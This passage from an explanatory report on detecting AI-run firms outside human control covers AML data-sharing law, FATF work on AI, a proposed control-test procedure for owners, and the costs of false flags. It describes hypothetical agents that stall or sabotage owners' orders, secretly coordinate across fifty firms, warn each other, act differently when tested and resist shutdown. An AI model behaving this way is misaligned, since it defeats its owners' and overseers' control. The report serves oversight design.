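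The banks later decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). They said they would look for a version that complied.

### Who holds which part of the evidence

Banks report suspicious activity to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a national agency that analyses the reports and passes useful ones to investigators. The American FIU is FinCEN. Other institutions hold evidence that an FIU may never receive.

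| Institution | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Identity checks and their own customers' payments | Accounts at other banks, and unpaid trade credit |
| FIUs | Reports from many banks | Firms that no bank has reported |
| Tax authorities | Yearly sales, costs and wages | The timing of most payments, and who made the decisions |
| Competition authorities | Complaints, and prices and documents from the markets they investigate | Routine data on other markets |
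| Company registries | Directors, addresses and, in some countries, owners | What the company does each day |
| Model providers | The agents' instructions and replies | Deliveries, bank records and other providers' customers |

Online marketplaces, which are not in the table, may hold the most useful records on the fifty suppliers. These records show which products each supplier sells, when it entered or left a product line, and what it charged each day. Without any bank data, a marketplace could see that the suppliers' product lines don't overlap, but it has little commercial reason to look and can check only its own listings.

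Financial institutions have intelligence they believe they can't share, although the law often allows more sharing than they assume, according to GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which reports the findings of an October summit of public authorities, financial institutions and charities. Financial intelligence units (FIUs) also receive reports that they can't match across borders. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority plans to coordinate its first joint analysis among national FIUs by the end of 2026, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF tightens risk based evaluations, delists four countries*.

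### Most legal gateways start with a crime

Better knowledge of the law would only partly help with AI-run firms, because most of the rules for sharing financial data concern suspected crime.

American banks generally have to report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve criminal money. They must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, if they can't find a reasonable explanation. This second duty covers some strange behaviour that isn't clearly criminal, but a supplier's payment to a warehouse for cables has an obvious explanation.

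Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets banks that register with FinCEN share information with each other, with protection from lawsuits, to identify possible money laundering or terrorist financing. Section 314(a) lets investigators ask banks across the country, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for people or companies reasonably suspected of those crimes. Neither section covers a group of firms that is suspicious only because its members behave alike.

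Tax records have stricter protection. Federal prosecutors generally need a court order to get a company's tax return for a criminal case unrelated to tax, and the judge must find reasonable cause to believe that somebody committed a specific crime. An analyst at the tax authority who noticed the fifty suppliers, like one at a statistical agency, would be allowed to tell few people.

In the EU, banks report money that they suspect comes from crime or will finance terrorism. A new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, also gives banks a formal way to share information in partnerships, mainly about customers who appear to present a higher risk or about whom the banks need more information to decide whether they do. A group of firms that breaks no obvious law and whose members each look like low-risk shops would be hard to fit into either the reporting or the sharing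 rules.

Competition law is the main exception. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the commission can order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to demand information about AI partnerships from OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies. Banks are exempt, but the commission could ask the suppliers for their own bank statements. The European Commission can open an inquiry into a whole sector when rigid prices or other circumstances suggest a problem with competition.

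A study of this kind is probably the best existing way to examine the fifty suppliers together. It might show that they divide a market among themselves, but such a study is not usually meant to establish whether anyone can stop them. The GCFFC summit found that a significant number of problems in financial crime fall between mandates, so no one is responsible for them. Loss of human control over ordinary firms seems to be another such problem.

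Legislators could close part of this gap by requiring firms to report certain facts even when nothing looks suspicious. American banks already do this for cash transactions above $10,000. A similar rule could require any firm above a certain size whose AI agents place orders without approval to name the person who can stop them. The drawback is that such a rule could produce a huge number of reports, and reports that everyone files are useful mainly for checking other evidence. FinCEN received about 21 million cash reports in its 2023 financial year.

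#### What FATF has said about AI

FATF has begun to study AI, mostly as a tool for criminals. Its 2025 *Horizon Scan* warns of laundering systems that AI agents run with minimal human oversight, rerouting payments in real time to avoid scrutiny. It also predicts that criminals will train models on ordinary payroll and trade payments to generate illegal payments that look the same. If that works, it would weaken tests on payment data in general, including tests for AI-run firms.

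Each of the scan's four laundering scenarios begins with a human criminal. In one, a professional launderer builds agents that make online purchases and move small sums through many accounts. The agents have unusual freedom, but they still serve somebody who wants the proceeds of a crime. The scan doesn't consider a lawful firm whose agents no longer act as their owner wishes.

More recent FATF work has continued to focus on crime. In July 2026, FATF listed AI-enabled scams among the emerging risks in virtual assets, according to the news agency ANI. *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (Muncaster, 2026) covers FATF's November proposals for disrupting the compounds that house large scam operations.

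FATF's work on decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning financial services that run on blockchain software with supposedly nobody in charge, may be a better precedent for AI-run firms. PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* (2026) reports that FATF wants governments to bring such platforms under anti-laundering rules. The warning implies that regulators should look at who actually controls a service, however it is labelled. With an AI-run firm, they would have to allow for the opposite mistake, where the paperwork names someone as the controller but that person has no real control.

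### From a flag to a finding

A flagged firm is only a candidate. There is no established procedure for checking whether its owner can learn what the firm is doing, change it and stop it, so the following is a proposal.

Agents can react quickly, so before contacting anyone else, investigators should ask the model provider to preserve its records, which it might otherwise delete within weeks. If they suspect a group, they should interview all the owners on the same day, because an agent that handles one owner's mail would see the interview letter as soon as it arrived and could warn the others.

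The interviewer would pick ten of last month's decisions at random and ask the owner to find out why the company made them. The owner may look things up, since nobody needs to remember every cable order. The agent could supply the answers, so the interviewer could also include a purchase the company never made. An owner who can really find out what the firm is doing should discover that the purchase isn't in the bank records, but one who only repeats the agent's answers may not.

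The interviewer should also ask how the business began, who recommended the software and who else gives instructions. If fifty owners separately name the same person, investigators have probably found a hidden conglomerate under human control.

To test whether the owner can change the firm, investigators need an instruction that the agent has some reason to resist. They learn very little if the agent agrees to use cheaper packaging. They would learn more if company twelve's owner told its agent to start selling the same products as company thirty-one. The agent might reasonably object that many firms already sell them. But if the owner insists and the agent delays, orders tiny quantities or sets a price that nobody would pay, that is evidence that the owner lacks control and that the two companies coordinate.

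Halting all orders for a day shows that the owner can pause the firm, but the activity may continue through other firms. When one of the fifty owners closed a company, its orders moved to the others within a week. Investigators should follow the company's stock, credit and customers for a month or two. They should also check later whether the agent still follows the new instructions, since some AI systems behave differently when they detect a test.

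Decision logs help investigators interpret the results of the live test. A logged order from the owner that the agent obeyed is better evidence than anything the owner does while an inspector watches. If the owner has never intervened, investigators have to rely on the live test.

An owner could fail the test because of a lost password, so failure wouldn't prove that an AI system had escaped control. Investigators could repeat the test with technical help from the model provider. If the owner then succeeds, people had lost control only in the weaker sense, where it is easy to regain. If the firm keeps trading after the owner, the provider and the bank have all tried to stop it, the finding is much more serious.

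A group needs its own test because each of the fifty owners could show that they can stop their own company even if nobody could stop all fifty together. Investigators could ask ten owners to halt their companies for two weeks and watch the other forty companies. Ordinary competitors wouldn't fill the ten companies' orders, lend to them and later give the customers back. If the forty do, the group as a whole is resisting the interruption.

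No authority has a general power to order all this from a firm that nobody suspects of a crime. In an ordinary market study, the owner would have to agree to the live tests. A bank might have more leverage, since it already has to understand its customers' business and can ask questions when something looks wrong. FATF's scan describes a financial institution that noticed unusual payments and asked the company for photographs of its premises. The background in the photographs closely resembled a forged document from an earlier customer, which indicated that the business was probably fictitious. A bank could similarly ask an owner to show that they can stop their company's outgoing payments.

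Proving responsibility in court would be harder. FATF's scan warns that the opaque reasoning of many AI systems can weaken their outputs as evidence. *Global governance gap*, a personal article by Swain, co-chair of an FATF working group, adds that assigning liability or showing a guilty mind is hard under traditional laws when agents carry out a scheme in seconds. A finding about control avoids part of this problem because it depends on what happened when the owner gave an order, not on what the agent intended.

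### The cost of being wrong

In the invented example, inspecting every firm that the first test flagged, at two days each, would take 20,790 working days, or about 95 inspectors working for a year. If the two tests were independent, using both would cut this to about four inspectors, but with the shared accountant the work would take 26 inspectors. Finding the accountant first would therefore be one of the best ways to save effort.

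They could also shorten the list by flagging only the most suspicious cases. In Hertha, 5% of the payment system's alerts were false when it flagged the 500 riskiest accounts, but 73% were false when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones. A short list might work for a coordinated group, because finding a few members can lead investigators to the others, as long as the ones they find first aren't always the clumsiest.

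Losing a bank account is much worse for a firm than being inspected. A shop that can't receive money from the marketplace or pay its warehouse may close within weeks, even if the bank later admits its mistake. Banks also have reasons to be too cautious, because they face penalties for missing criminals but lose little by dropping a small customer. Some therefore stop serving whole categories of customers, a practice called de-risking. Aurora's report warns that a flag can lead to anything from inconvenience to financial exclusion, and MAS gives undue de-risking as a reason to expand COSMIC carefully.

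These mistakes may fall mostly on certain groups. The Dutch central bank's *Integrity Supervision in Focus* (2026) points out that policies that appear neutral can cause indirect discrimination. Immigrant shopkeepers who share an accountant, borrow from relatives and buy from the same wholesaler would trigger several of the tests for a coordinated group.

The evidence needed should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged firm belongs to a group, *B* the harm prevented by acting against a real member, and *C* the harm the same action would do to an innocent firm. Acting is worthwhile if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

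Suppose, again with invented figures, that *B* is $100,000. If a written question costs an innocent firm $500, it is justified when *p* is above 0.5%. An inspection that costs the firm $5,000 is justified above about 5%, and closing its account, at a cost of $200,000, above 67%. One test, with a precision of 4%, would justify questions but not quite an inspection. Two tests with the shared accountant, at 11%, would justify an inspection. Closing an account would be justified only with two independent tests, at 76%, and even then about a quarter of the closed accounts would belong to innocent firms.

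The weak point of this calculation is *B*. Someone who believes that coordinated AI-run firms could cause a catastrophe might put it at $100 million per firm, which would lower the threshold for closing an account to 0.2%. That would justify closing all 10,395 accounts that the first test flagged, based on a harm that nobody has observed. But even if the danger is that large, closing one account prevents very little harm if the group can move the closed company's orders to its other members within a week, and it alerts the group that somebody is looking.

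Missing a real group could still be harmful, particularly if it becomes harder to stop as it grows. This is a good reason to spend money on questioning firms, inspecting them and preserving records, which investigators can do early without putting an innocent firm out of business. It is a weaker reason to let banks act on a statistical flag alone.

Pooling data reduces privacy even for firms that nobody flags. A small company's payments can reveal its owner's health, debts and friends. Aurora's report describes a shared database as a potential "honeypot" for criminals and hostile states, and warns that encrypted records aren't necessarily anonymous, because somebody with the key can trace them back to a person. Some governments accept this loss of privacy to fight specific crimes. In August 2026, Regulation Asia reported that South Korea had allowed financial, telecom and police data to be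 shared without users' consent to fight phone scams.

The case for doing the same to find AI-run groups is weaker, since phone scams have known victims and these groups may not exist. A narrower design would keep payment data at each bank and share only coded lists of suppliers that reveal nothing except a match. Investigators could then ask for the records of a particular cluster, and a judge or regulator would check the request. This design would probably miss some groups that a full database would find. In Aurora, the version that kept payment data at each institution found slightly under 70% of the launderers, compared with about 75% for the encrypted shared database, and it missed more of the links between launderers.
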